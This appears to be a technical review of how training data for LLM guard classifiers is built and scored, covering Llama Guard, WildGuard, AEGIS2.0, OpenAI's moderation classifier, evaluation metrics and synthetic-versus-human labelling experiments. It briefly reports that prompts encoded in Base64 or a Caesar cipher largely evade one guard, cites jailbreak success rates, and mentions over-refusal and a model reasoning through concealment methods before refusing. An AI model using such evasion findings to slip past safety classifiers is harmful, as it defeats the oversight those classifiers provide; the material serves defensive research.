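# Synthetic and human-annotated training data for LLM guard models

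## What guard models do and where their training data comes from

A guard model is a classifier that checks the messages sent to or from a large language model and flags those that break a safety policy. It is usually a language model itself, often a small one, that its developers have fine-tuned (trained further) on examples labeled safe or unsafe. Most guard models now learn from a mixture of examples from people and examples from other language models. How developers combine them affects how much harmful content the classifier catches and how many harmless messages it wrongly flags.

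An input guard reads the user's message before the main model answers, and an output guard reads the answer before the user does. After an input guard reads a message, the surrounding software can allow it, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it for review, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open input guard. A guard need not share an architecture or weights with the model it protects, as Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) note in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, so a developer can retrain or replace the guard without changing the main model.

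When a guard model flags a message, the system usually returns a fixed refusal. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, propose a softer response in which the guard writes a short explanation of the risk, the software puts it before the user's message, and the main model answers with both in its prompt. In their tests, this added roughly 2% to 10% to response time, depending on how many messages were harmful and so needed a second pass. Running the guard in parallel with the main model, and interrupting the answer only if the guard flags the message, would reduce the delay further.

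### Separate labels for prompts and responses

Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, set the format that many later guard models follow. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an input with four parts: a list of harm categories with a plain description of what each one forbids, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model then generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line with the codes of the violated categories. Because the verdict is the first token (word-sized piece of text) of the output, the probability of "unsafe" at that point also serves as a score, and a developer can choose how high the score must be before the system acts on it.

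Because the categories are part of the input, a developer can swap them for a different policy. To train the model to use the list it is given, Inan and colleagues altered some training examples by deleting the violated categories from the list and changing the label to "safe".

The instruction about whose messages to judge matters because either side of a conversation can be unsafe when the other is safe. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning. When a user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses, only the prompt is unsafe. Llama Guard's training set contains 6,769 unsafe prompts and 7,447 unsafe responses, so at least 678 of its pairs combine a safe prompt with an unsafe response.

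A single label for a whole exchange doesn't show whether the prompt or the response was unsafe. For *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia had people label whole dialogues, so an "unsafe" label could rest on the user's message alone. A response classifier trained on such labels would learn that refusals are harmful. The team kept the human label for the prompt and, where that label was "unsafe", had three language models, known as an LLM jury, vote on the response.

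Some developers add a third label, for refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), the response is harmless whether the assistant explains the command or refuses because it mistakes the question for one about violence. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) give this example in *WILDGUARD* and conclude that harm labels alone cannot detect an assistant that refuses too much.

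### Llama Guard's training set and what followed

The original Llama Guard was trained on very little data. Inan and colleagues took opening messages that people had written for an Anthropic dataset about harmless assistant behaviour. An internal version of Meta's Llama model generated the responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, specialists in provoking harmful output, then gave each prompt and each response a verdict and a category. Of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters were used for fine-tuning and the rest for testing. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and 89 about suicide and self-harm.

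On the held-out quarter, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses on AUPRC, a measure defined below on which 1 is perfect. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764 and 0.769 on the same items. This comparison favours Llama Guard because the test items came from the same collection, policy and labellers as its training items. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations with its own definition of harm, Llama Guard scored 0.626 against 0.588 for OpenAI's service. On OpenAI's own moderation set, it scored slightly lower than OpenAI's service, 0.847 against 0.856. Inan and colleagues also warned that their data was in English, that they could not promise full coverage of their policy, and that hostile instructions inside a message might alter the verdict.

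Before 2023, developers mostly relied on closed moderation services. According to *ProGuard* (2025), open guard models came next, followed by guards that also handle images and guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict. Guards have also become small enough for phones. Fedorov and colleagues compressed a later Llama Guard to 440 megabytes. Meanwhile, training sets grew about two hundredfold. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compiled the sizes and ran 18 guard models on a common test. The table lists six of them with their F1 scores in per cent, which combine missed harm and false alarms into one number.

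| Guard model | Year | Labelled items | F1, prompts | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 7B | 2023 | 13,997 | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2024 | 10,500 | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 2024 | 86,759 | 86.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2025 | 1.19 million | 88.4 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 2025 | 1.91 million | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 2026 | 2.80 million | 88.3 | 86.1 |

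Wu and colleagues call the link between more data and better guards only suggestive, and the underlying language models also improved over the same years. On prompts, WildGuard comes within five points of PolyGuard with less than a twentieth of the data. The labels used to score the guards are also largely machine-made. Three language models voted on the correct labels, and people intervened only where none of the models in the majority could quote a passage to support its verdict.

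The same test also covers reasoning, a newer kind of text that some models write before answering. When asked how to hide mace from airport security, one model worked through concealment methods in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. The 18 guards averaged an F1 of 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on final responses and 66.3 on reasoning.

### Who wrote the text, and who labelled it

Developers often call training data "synthetic" without saying whether a language model wrote the text, assigned the label, or did both. The text and the label can each come from a person or a model, which gives four combinations.

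- People wrote the text and people labelled it. The prompts in Llama Guard's training set are of this kind.
- People wrote the text and a machine labelled it. Rao and colleagues took messages from two public collections of chat logs and let OpenAI's moderation service decide which were harmful.
- A machine wrote the text and people labelled it. For their test set, Rao and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 1,725 model-generated exchanges.
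- A machine wrote the text and the label came from a machine too. The developers of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a small guard against jailbreaks and disguised requests, fixed the label of each generated example before generating it. The instruction supplies the label, and nobody infers it afterwards from the text.

A single training example can combine work by people and models. In Llama Guard's data, a person wrote the prompt, a model wrote the response, and a person labelled both. In *AEGIS2.0*, the prompt and response of one dialogue can have labels from different sources.

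Published descriptions of where training data comes from are not always reliable. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes WildGuard's training labels as human-annotated. By Rao and colleagues' own account, GPT-4 checked and re-sorted much of the generated material, OpenAI's service labelled the chat logs, and people audited a sample of 500 items. Ghosh and colleagues also list the training set as not human-labelled. Only 1.14% of the 464,092 training rows behind *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* contain text that its team generated with a language model, but that figure excludes any model-written text already in the public datasets among the other rows.

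### Why developers mix sources

The most obvious reason to generate training data is that real harmful messages are scarce. Huang and colleagues say they make up a very small fraction of traffic in most applications, but give no measurement. If the rate were one in a thousand, a team labelling randomly chosen chat logs would have to read a million messages to find a thousand harmful ones, and most of those would fall into a few common categories. A language model can produce requests about a rare category on demand. *HaloGuard 1.0* takes this approach furthest. Its developers divided their constitution, a written set of rules about restricted and permitted content, into 2,940 subcategories and generated a harmless counterpart for each harmful one.

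Human labelling is also slow and expensive. The *AEGIS2.0* dataset required 12 annotators, a separate quality team and 86,736 annotations, with auditors rechecking 10% to 15% of each batch. The work is also distressing, because annotators read requests about child abuse and suicide for hours at a time.

Attackers can rephrase, translate or encode the same request without limit, so no annotation team can write out every variant by hand. PolyGuard 8B, the best model on prompts in Wu and colleagues' test, had an F1 of 91.2 over all prompts but only 4.6 on prompts encoded with simple schemes such as Base64 or a Caesar cipher. This gap looks easy to fill, since a short script could encode a whole training set overnight, but training on that data wouldn't guarantee that a model could handle other encodings.

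A company may also generate its own text because some public datasets forbid commercial use, but generated text can carry restrictions too. Ghosh and colleagues rule out ToxicChat, BeaverTails and WildGuard's data for commercial training because each contains text from a model whose terms or training data limit reuse. Developers disagree about which datasets are usable. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) sorted public data into 75,112 rows open to commercial use and 22,332 rows for research only, and they put WildGuard's data in the commercial group.

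However, generated text may not resemble what real users type. *HaloGuard 1.0* observes that model-written prompts tend to be clean and uniform in style, and a classifier can look accurate on them while being unprepared for typos, slang and half-finished thoughts. Its developers tried to compensate by imitating the style of real collections. *NodeSyn* (2026) provides some evidence that guards respond differently to the two kinds of text. It compared three unnamed guards on exchanges about self-harm. One guard flagged 2.08% of exchanges that began with human-written queries and 4.16% of those that began with ordinary synthetic ones, while another flagged 0.60% and 0.56%. The answers may also have differed in how harmful they were, so the source of the queries need not be the cause. Even so, testing the first guard only on synthetic queries would have overestimated its flag rate on human-written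 ones by a factor of two.

Machine labels carry a different risk, because a classifier trained on them also learns the labelling model's mistakes. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues labelled their training prompts with Llama Guard 3, which had performed best among several candidates. Even so, its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores over the separate harm categories, was only 0.517 on independently labelled test items. The smaller classifiers trained on its labels did not copy all its mistakes. One wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, against 4.8% for Llama Guard 3, but that is a difference of about six prompts in a test of 600, too small to support a firm conclusion. Labels can also be wrong when they are set by the instruction used to generate the example. A model told to write a harmful request may write a harmless one, which will still enter the training set labelled as harmful.

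### How researchers score guard models and labels

Nearly every measure starts from four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful items the guard flags, false positives (FP) are benign items it flags, false negatives (FN) are harmful items it misses, and true negatives (TN) are benign items it lets through.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are harmful.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the guard flags.
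- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign items that the guard flags.

Precision and F1 depend on how common harm is in the test set, and overlooking this is the easiest way to misread a guard model's results. The table shows a hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, applied first to a million messages of which 0.1% are harmful, and then to a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign items.

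| | Live traffic | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benign items | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| True positives | 900 | 900 |
| False positives | 9,990 | 10 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 98.9% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. In live traffic it flags 10,890 messages, about eleven in twelve of them harmless. Precision equals pr / (pr + (1 − p)f), where p is the prevalence of harm, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. When p is tiny, precision depends mainly on f. For half the flags in this example to be correct, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.09%.

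Real guards are further from that than the hypothetical one. On the prompts in Wu and colleagues' test, more than half of which were unsafe, PolyGuard 8B had a recall of 90.4%, a false positive rate of 9.1% and a precision of 91.9%. If only 0.1% of traffic were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 1%.

The false positive rate depends on which benign items the testers choose, though not on prevalence. Many safety benchmarks contain no benign items, including all five that da Cruz Filho and colleagues collected, so the team set aside 600 harmless prompts to measure false alarms. They favoured hard negatives, benign prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, which should produce more false alarms than everyday messages.

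F1 describes a guard at one threshold. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers them all. One lowers the threshold step by step, records precision P and recall R at each step k, and adds up the precision values weighted by the gain in recall:

AUPRC = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Inan and colleagues chose AUPRC because developers need different balances between missed harm and false alarms. It requires a score for every item, so they could not compute it for GPT-4, which returned only verdicts. AUPRC also depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, which is roughly what a classifier that guesses at random would score. Part of the gap between Llama Guard's 0.945 on its own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat may therefore reflect different shares of harmful items in the two sets.

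Attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden content. It usually describes the guard and the main model together, since either one can stop an attack. Rao and colleagues report that adding WildGuard cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%. Whether 2.4% is low depends on how often an attacker can try. If every attempt had an independent 2.4% chance, fifty attempts would give about a 70% chance of at least one success, and real attackers also learn from their failures.

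All of these scores assume that the labels are right. To check, researchers have several people label the same items and measure how far they agree beyond chance, commonly with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the observed agreement, which is the share of annotator pairs who gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. E is the agreement expected by chance, which is the sum of the squares of each label's share. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

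Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 items. If their labels split evenly between safe and unsafe, E = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If 90% of each annotator's labels are "safe", E = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and κ = (0.8 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. In the second case, only 20 of the 200 labels are "unsafe", and the 20 disagreements account for all of them, so the annotators never agreed that an item was unsafe.

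Raw agreement can be high by chance when most labels fall in one category. Ghosh and colleagues report agreement of about 74% for *AEGIS2.0*, while Rao and colleagues report kappas of 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for response harm on their test set. We can't tell which team's annotators agreed more without knowing how the *AEGIS2.0* labels were split between categories.

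## Experiments that add synthetic data to human-labelled data

A developer can measure what synthetic data contributes by training a classifier on human-labelled examples, training it again with generated examples added, and comparing the results. OpenAI did this for the classifier behind its moderation service, which Inan and colleagues later used as a baseline for Llama Guard. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built the classifier and how it performed on real customer traffic.

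The classifier is a small GPT model with eight outputs, one for each category of harm. Five categories are broad: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover severe cases, namely sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

Some of these categories are rare. Markov and colleagues also found that 0.04% of prompts sampled from OpenAI's users involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At a rate of 0.04%, finding 1,000 prompts about self-harm would require searching about 2.5 million random prompts. In another of the paper's samples, the rate was 0.09%, which would lower that number to about 1.1 million.

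Classifiers trained on public datasets performed poorly on OpenAI's real traffic. The datasets consist mostly of short texts from places like Wikipedia and Twitter, while OpenAI's customers sent much longer messages, often with worked examples for the model to imitate. The datasets' definitions also differed from OpenAI's. On OpenAI's own test set, its new classifier scored 0.797 AUPRC on hate, compared with 0.691 for Perspective, Google's comment-scoring service. On Jigsaw, a public set of toxic comments, Perspective scored higher on the main "toxic" label, 0.977 to 0.930, even though OpenAI had trained its classifier on about half of Jigsaw's training data. However, OpenAI's categories matched that label only roughly.

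### Finding rare examples in real traffic

Markov and colleagues relied mainly on active learning, in which developers use the current classifier's scores to choose what people label next. Each round had four steps.

1. The team drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with the latest classifier.
2. They selected items in three ways: at random, from those scoring above a threshold in some category, and from those scoring closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
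3. They pooled the selections and weighted them by metadata, in proportion to the square root of each group's size. A group of 10,000 items therefore got ten times the weight of a group of 100, instead of a hundred times.
4. People labelled the chosen items, and the team retrained the classifier on the larger set.

To test the method, the team started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 production items and labelling about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the actively selected items were undesired in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the randomly selected ones. For self-harm the rates were 1.85% and 0.09%, so 2,000 labels would yield about 37 self-harm examples with active learning and about 2 with random selection. By the end, active learning had improved the classifier more than random selection did in every category.

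But active learning can miss a kind of harmful text if the classifier confidently scores it as safe. That text can then enter the training set only through the random selections, where it is as rare as in the data being sampled.

Markov and colleagues also checked the human labels. Raw agreement is a poor measure of label quality when nearly everything is safe, so they audited each category separately, using 10 items that annotators had marked undesired and 10 that the classifier had scored above 50%. They also periodically split the training set in half, trained a model on each half, used it to score the other half, and flagged items where the model disagreed with the existing label. They then audited a sample of the flagged items, and if more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, people relabelled all the flagged items.

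### Three uses for generated text

The team first used generated text to start active learning, which needs a classifier already trained on some examples. Good public data on self-harm and graphic violence was hard to find, so the team had GPT-3 write some. For self-harm, they wrote a prompt template and filled its slots at random with details such as the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text, the writing level and a word that had to appear, such as "camera". The prompt also told GPT-3 not to use the phrase "self-harm", which would have made the examples too easy to recognise. People then labelled the synthetic text.

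Some subcategories remained nearly empty after several rounds of active learning. For these, Markov and colleagues showed the model existing undesired examples and asked it for more. People labelled the results and checked them for biases that the model might have amplified. The team reports a "nontrivial performance improvement" from this but gives no figure.

They also used synthetic text to correct bias about identity groups. Earlier versions of the classifier had scored "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the slot either with an identity group, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. Neither "black" nor "selfish" alone predicts the label, so the classifier has to learn the combination. The choice of subject determines the label, so nobody needs to label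 the sentences individually.

The matched prompts in *HaloGuard 1.0* extend this contrast to a whole training corpus, which has 440,545 harmful prompts, 602,769 harmless prompts close to a particular rule, and 216,137 ordinary harmless prompts. OpenAI's templates reduced the bias but did not remove it. Markov and colleagues say the word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and the word "her" could still raise the sexual score.

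To find weaknesses of this kind, the team also tested which tokens the classifier relied on. They removed tokens from training examples one at a time until the score fell below 0.8, which shortened the average example from 722.3 characters to 15.9. The remaining text should be the part that drove the prediction. They checked these remnants against keyword lists and other companies' moderation services, and estimated that about 97% were indeed unsafe.

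They read the other 3% by hand. In some cases a full stop had contributed to the score, and in others nearly the whole example remained, a sign that the classifier had memorised it. The classifier also handled typos and disguised words poorly. The phrase "all immigrants." scored as hateful by itself, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. People attacking the classifier by hand found that a "#" raised the hate score, because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. In response, the team added more synthetic examples and changed the mix of sources.

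### What each batch of data added

In their most informative experiment, Markov and colleagues added training data in stages. The first training set had about 90,000 public examples, including web text that OpenAI's annotators had labelled. The second added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and the third added 60,000 labelled examples from production traffic. They trained a model on each set three times and averaged the AUPRC on a validation set from production.

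They also trained every version with domain-adversarial training, a method that uses unlabelled production text to make a classifier less dependent on features peculiar to its labelled data. A second component, the critic, learns to tell public text from production text by looking at the classifier's internal representation. The classifier learns to label correctly while making the two hard to tell apart:

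minimise [classification loss + λ × max over critics of |average critic score on public text − average critic score on production text|]

The team set λ to 0.01 and used 100,000 unlabelled production items. In the table, "adv." marks the versions trained this way.

| Category | Public | + synthetic | + production | Public, adv. | + synthetic, adv. | + production, adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
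| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 | 0.730 | 0.745 | 0.939 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 | 0.491 | 0.476 | 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 | 0.529 | 0.531 | 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 | 0.369 | 0.356 | 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 | 0.281 | 0.296 | 0.632 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 | 0.759 | 0.777 | 0.936 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 | 0.643 | 0.577 | 0.854 |
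| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 | 0.453 | 0.507 | 0.533 |

Without adversarial training, synthetic data helped most with hate, hateful threats and sexual content involving minors. It raised the self-harm score only slightly, from 0.063 to 0.086, and adding production examples then raised it to 0.621. For graphic violence, synthetic data lowered the score from 0.165 to 0.093, and production examples then raised it to 0.443. Averaged over the eight categories, the synthetic examples added 0.073 and the production examples added a further 0.255, although there were fewer production examples.

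With adversarial training, the average gain from synthetic data fell to 0.001. The hate score fell slightly, from 0.491 to 0.476, while graphic violence rose from 0.453 to 0.507. The average gain may have shrunk because the synthetic examples and the adversarial training corrected some of the same faults, such as reliance on cues found only in public datasets. The 0.134 gain on hate that Markov and colleagues highlight therefore appeared only without adversarial training. They credit that gain to the contrast between identity groups and objects, but they added all 69,000 examples at once and did not test a set without the contrast.

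The experiment also had no version trained on public and production data without the synthetic examples, so we can't tell how much synthetic data helps, if at all, once a developer has 60,000 labelled production examples.

The figures for rare categories may be unstable too. OpenAI's validation set had about 5,500 items. If the team drew it at random, it would contain about 14 examples of graphic violence and 5 of self-harm, based on the rates in their random sample. Repeating the training three times does not reduce this instability, because each run is evaluated on the same few examples.

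### When more generated text made the classifier worse

Markov and colleagues also tried uncurated synthetic data. They generated twice as many examples as they had in their labelled training set and took the labels from the prompts. If a prompt asked for undesired text, or showed the model only undesired examples, they labelled the output as undesired. Adding this data hurt performance, but they don't report by how much.

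The OpenAI team's explanation is that most earlier successes with synthetic data came from projects with few labels, where even noisy examples help. OpenAI already had a large, carefully labelled set, and adding wrong labels made it less accurate. For instance, if two-thirds of the combined set were generated and 15% of the generated labels were wrong, 10% of all the labels would be wrong, even if every original label were correct.

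Other experiments from around the same time had produced the opposite result. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) reports that large amounts of generated text improved several hate-speech classifiers, including on unfamiliar examples. *Character-level HyperNetworks for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes one such set of generated text. Its developers fine-tuned ten GPT-2 models, one on the hateful text and one on the harmless text from each of five public datasets, and generated 10 million examples. They then used another classifier to check whether the examples meant to be hateful actually were. This work differed from OpenAI's failed attempt in its checking and in the small size of the original datasets, so it does not contradict Markov and colleagues' explanation.

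More recent data shows how poorly a label taken from the prompt can match the text. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to write short monologues in which a character gives a positive or negative view of an identity group. Six models judged the 791,283 usable outputs and classed only 13.9% as hate speech. Half of the prompts asked for a negative view. If those prompts produced half of the usable outputs, labelling all of that half as hateful would have been wrong at least 72% of the time. Prompts that asked directly for hate speech would probably give more accurate labels, since a negative opinion need not be hateful.

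The kind of labelling error may matter as much as the number of errors. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, randomly corrupted training labels and found that a small classifier kept a strong F1 even when a large fraction of them were wrong. Random errors partly cancel out, but a generator that keeps writing harmless text for the same category produces consistent errors, and a classifier can learn that pattern.

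### Adding checked synthetic text to existing detectors

Zhang and colleagues used the six models' classifications as labels and balanced the data across 34 identity groups, which left 67,452 examples. They then used this set to further train four hate-speech detectors already trained on earlier datasets. Each detector's average F1 over four benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 4.3 points.

Most of that gain came from one benchmark, HateBenchSet, which is machine-written. The average result on the other three, which consist of posts by people, is less favourable.

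| Detector | Change in F1, machine-written benchmark | Average change in F1, three human-written benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | −0.8 |

Cardiff-RoBERTa, the best of the four detectors before the synthetic training, had been trained on 13 hate-speech datasets. Its F1 on Davidson, a set of tweets, dropped from 90.8 to 84.6 after the synthetic training. The detectors may have lost some of their earlier training because this last stage used only synthetic examples. Mixing the original and synthetic data in one run might have avoided the loss, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that. They also did not continue training on an equal amount of new human-written data, so some of the gains could come from extra training alone.

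### Adding machine-written explanations to human labels

Synthetic text can also supplement human-labelled examples without adding new conversations. In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started from BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers in which people had marked the harm categories. They gave each exchange and its human label to GPT-4o or a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and asked for a critique explaining why the label applied. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard, on up to 15,000 exchanges with their labels and critiques.

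ThinkGuard, the resulting model, gives its verdict first and its explanation second. The training objective adds two losses, one for the label and one for the words of the critique given that label:

L = L(label | conversation) + L(critique | conversation, label)

Because the verdict comes before the critique, the critique can't change it when the guard is running, and a system can stop the model before it writes the critique. Any improvement in the verdict has to come from what the model learned during training.

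As a control, Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on the labels without the critiques. The table gives F1 in per cent on four benchmarks, including the public test set that Markov and colleagues released.

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3 | Labels only | Labels and critiques | Effect of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 64.5 | 83.7 | 82.3 | −1.4 |
| ToxicChat | 43.4 | 56.0 | 63.5 | +7.5 |
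| OpenAI moderation | 77.2 | 75.6 | 75.4 | −0.2 |
| WildGuardMix | 72.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 | +4.9 |

The critiques slightly lowered scores on BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the training examples, though a loss that small also depends on how reliable the labels are. They clearly raised scores on two of the three benchmarks that were not used for training. On the third, the OpenAI set, fine-tuning lowered the F1 of Llama Guard 3 with or without critiques. The pattern is much the same for AUPRC, which rose by 6.2 points on ToxicChat and 4.3 on WildGuardMix but fell by 1.4 on the OpenAI set.

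Wen and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, a 27-point rise over Llama Guard 3 in macro-F1 on BeaverTails. Nearly all of the rise came from the human labels, which alone raised macro-F1 from 49.4 to 75.4. Adding the critiques raised it to 76.4. Accuracy rose from 65.2% to 79.1% with labels alone and to 81.2% with critiques added. They count an unsafe verdict as correct only if the model names the right categories, so part of any gain may come from better categorisation of harm rather than better detection. They do not report how much the scores vary between training runs.

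The order of verdict and explanation also affected the scores. With 15,000 examples, a model that explained first had a macro-F1 of 69.3, seven points below ThinkGuard, which gives its verdict first. The explanation-first model's F1 was 81.7, and ThinkGuard's was 82.3. With 9,000 examples, explaining first gave a higher F1 (71.0 against 69.9) but still a lower macro-F1.

Na's results cast more doubt on whether explanations improve verdicts. Na trained the same models on a corpus of 127,465 examples, with and without the machine-written reasoning it already included. The reasoning comes before the verdict. A 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model averaged an F1 of 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, over three runs each. T5, a smaller and older model, scored 72.97 with reasoning and 80.02 without. When Na had a trained guard write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only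 about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the model wrote its reasoning.

The two studies differ in the order of the output, the size of the model and the amount of data, so both can be right. Explanations may help more with 15,000 labelled examples than with 127,465. Gains and losses like those in Wen and colleagues' table can also offset each other in a single average.

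Besides explanations, a machine can add severity scores to human labels. In *FlexGuard* (2026), a language model follows a written rubric to score how severe each example is, which lets a developer make the guard stricter or more lenient. A control version was trained on scores that added no information to the labels, drawn at random around 20 out of 100 for safe examples and around 80 for unsafe ones. It became only slightly more robust to changes in strictness, while the version trained on the rubric scores improved substantially. The benefit therefore came from the judging model's assessment of severity, not merely from replacing two labels with a scale.

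### Changing the mix without changing the size

Adding synthetic data to a training set changes both the mix and the amount. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026), a study of models that remove identifying details from animal health records, illustrates how much the amount can change. If a developer keeps R real examples and wants synthetic ones to make up a share f of the total, the number needed is

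S = fR / (1 − f)

Adding 1,249 synthetic records to the 1,249 real ones makes the set half synthetic, and adding 3,747 makes it three-quarters synthetic. The most synthetic set in the study had 11,631 records, over nine times as many as the real set. A better score with that set could come from the proportion of synthetic data, the larger amount of data or the additional training steps that come with more data.

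Replacing human examples with synthetic ones while keeping the total constant would separate these effects. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this for a guard model. *ExpGuard* (2026) retrained its guard with each data source removed in turn, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) compared Roblox's guard with a version trained only on public datasets, but the training set shrank in both cases, so these experiments don't separate the effects either. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) varied the synthetic share from 0 to 50%, but in general language models rather than classifiers. It found that larger models tolerated about twice the synthetic share that smaller ones did.

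The closest experiment, in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024), concerns fact-checking and question answering. Ashok and May replaced growing shares of each of eight human-made datasets with examples written by GPT-3.5, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each mixture and tested it on human-written examples. On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human data reduced performance only slightly, while replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. With 5,000 examples in total, models trained on 125 human examples and 4,875 synthetic ones reliably beat models trained on synthetic data alone.

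Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match a few human ones. They fitted a curve, y = a₀ + a₁ log x, to the performance y of models trained on x synthetic examples. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new performance y*, and solved for the size of a purely synthetic set that would perform equally well, x = exp((y* − a₀) / a₁). On WANLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the 200 human examples were worth more than 17,000 additional synthetic ones. At that rate, a human example is the better purchase unless it costs over 85 times as much as a synthetic one. The ratio varies widely, though, and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the median estimate was only 237 synthetic examples.

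These results may not carry over to guard models. In fact-checking, a source text largely settles whether a claim is right, but a safety label depends on a policy, and policies vary between companies. A few human examples might matter more for guard models, because they show how a company applies its policy, or less, if the policy is already in the generator's prompt. Ashok and May also replaced text and labels together. A test on guard models would need to replace them separately to show whether people should supply the text or the labels.

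Developers usually have a fixed budget rather than a fixed number of examples. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares synthetic and human data at equal cost for training chat models on preferences between answers. Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. After that, adding more helped little and made one model worse. The same money bought only 76 to 769 human examples from one dataset, and models trained on them barely improved. Human data became competitive at about $13,000, but it did not beat synthetic data at any budget where the experiment tested both. The experiment did not test mixtures of the two.

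One likely reason for the early plateau is that a single 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic examples and a single model judged them. Zhang and colleagues offer some support for this. They varied the number of generators while keeping the size of a fully synthetic training set at 10,000. For text about five identity groups, their table shows average F1 rising from 72.4 with one generator to 76.4 with eight, while their text gives 69.1 and 76.1. Both pairs of figures show an improvement, but its size is unclear.

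## Experiments that remove one part of a mixed training set

Researchers can also remove one part of a finished mixture, retrain the classifier and see which scores change. This experiment, called an ablation, measures what that part adds when all the others are present. A useful part can appear to add nothing if another part of the mixture has the same effect.

Two open datasets for guard models come with ablations. WildGuardMix (2024) is mostly machine-written text with machine labels. Aegis 2.0 (2025) takes its prompts from existing collections, and people assigned most of its labels.

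### How WildGuardMix was put together

Rao and colleagues divided WildGuardMix into WildGuardTrain, which they used to train the WildGuard model, and WildGuardTest, a smaller set that people labelled. WildGuardTrain has 86,759 items: 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with a response. About 87% of the items are synthetic, 11% are prompts that annotators wrote for earlier datasets, and 2% are messages from real chats.

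| Part of WildGuardTrain | Items | Share | Writer of the prompts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic adversarial | 40,356 | 46.5% | Models, using tactics from real chats | GPT-4 or the generating instruction |
| Synthetic vanilla | 31,523 | 36.3% | GPT-4 | GPT-4 or the generating instruction |
| Complex responses | 3,501 | 4.0% | GPT-4 | The generating instruction |
| Annotator-written | 9,491 | 10.9% | People | GPT-4 |
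| Real chats | 1,888 | 2.2% | Users of chat services | OpenAI's moderation service |

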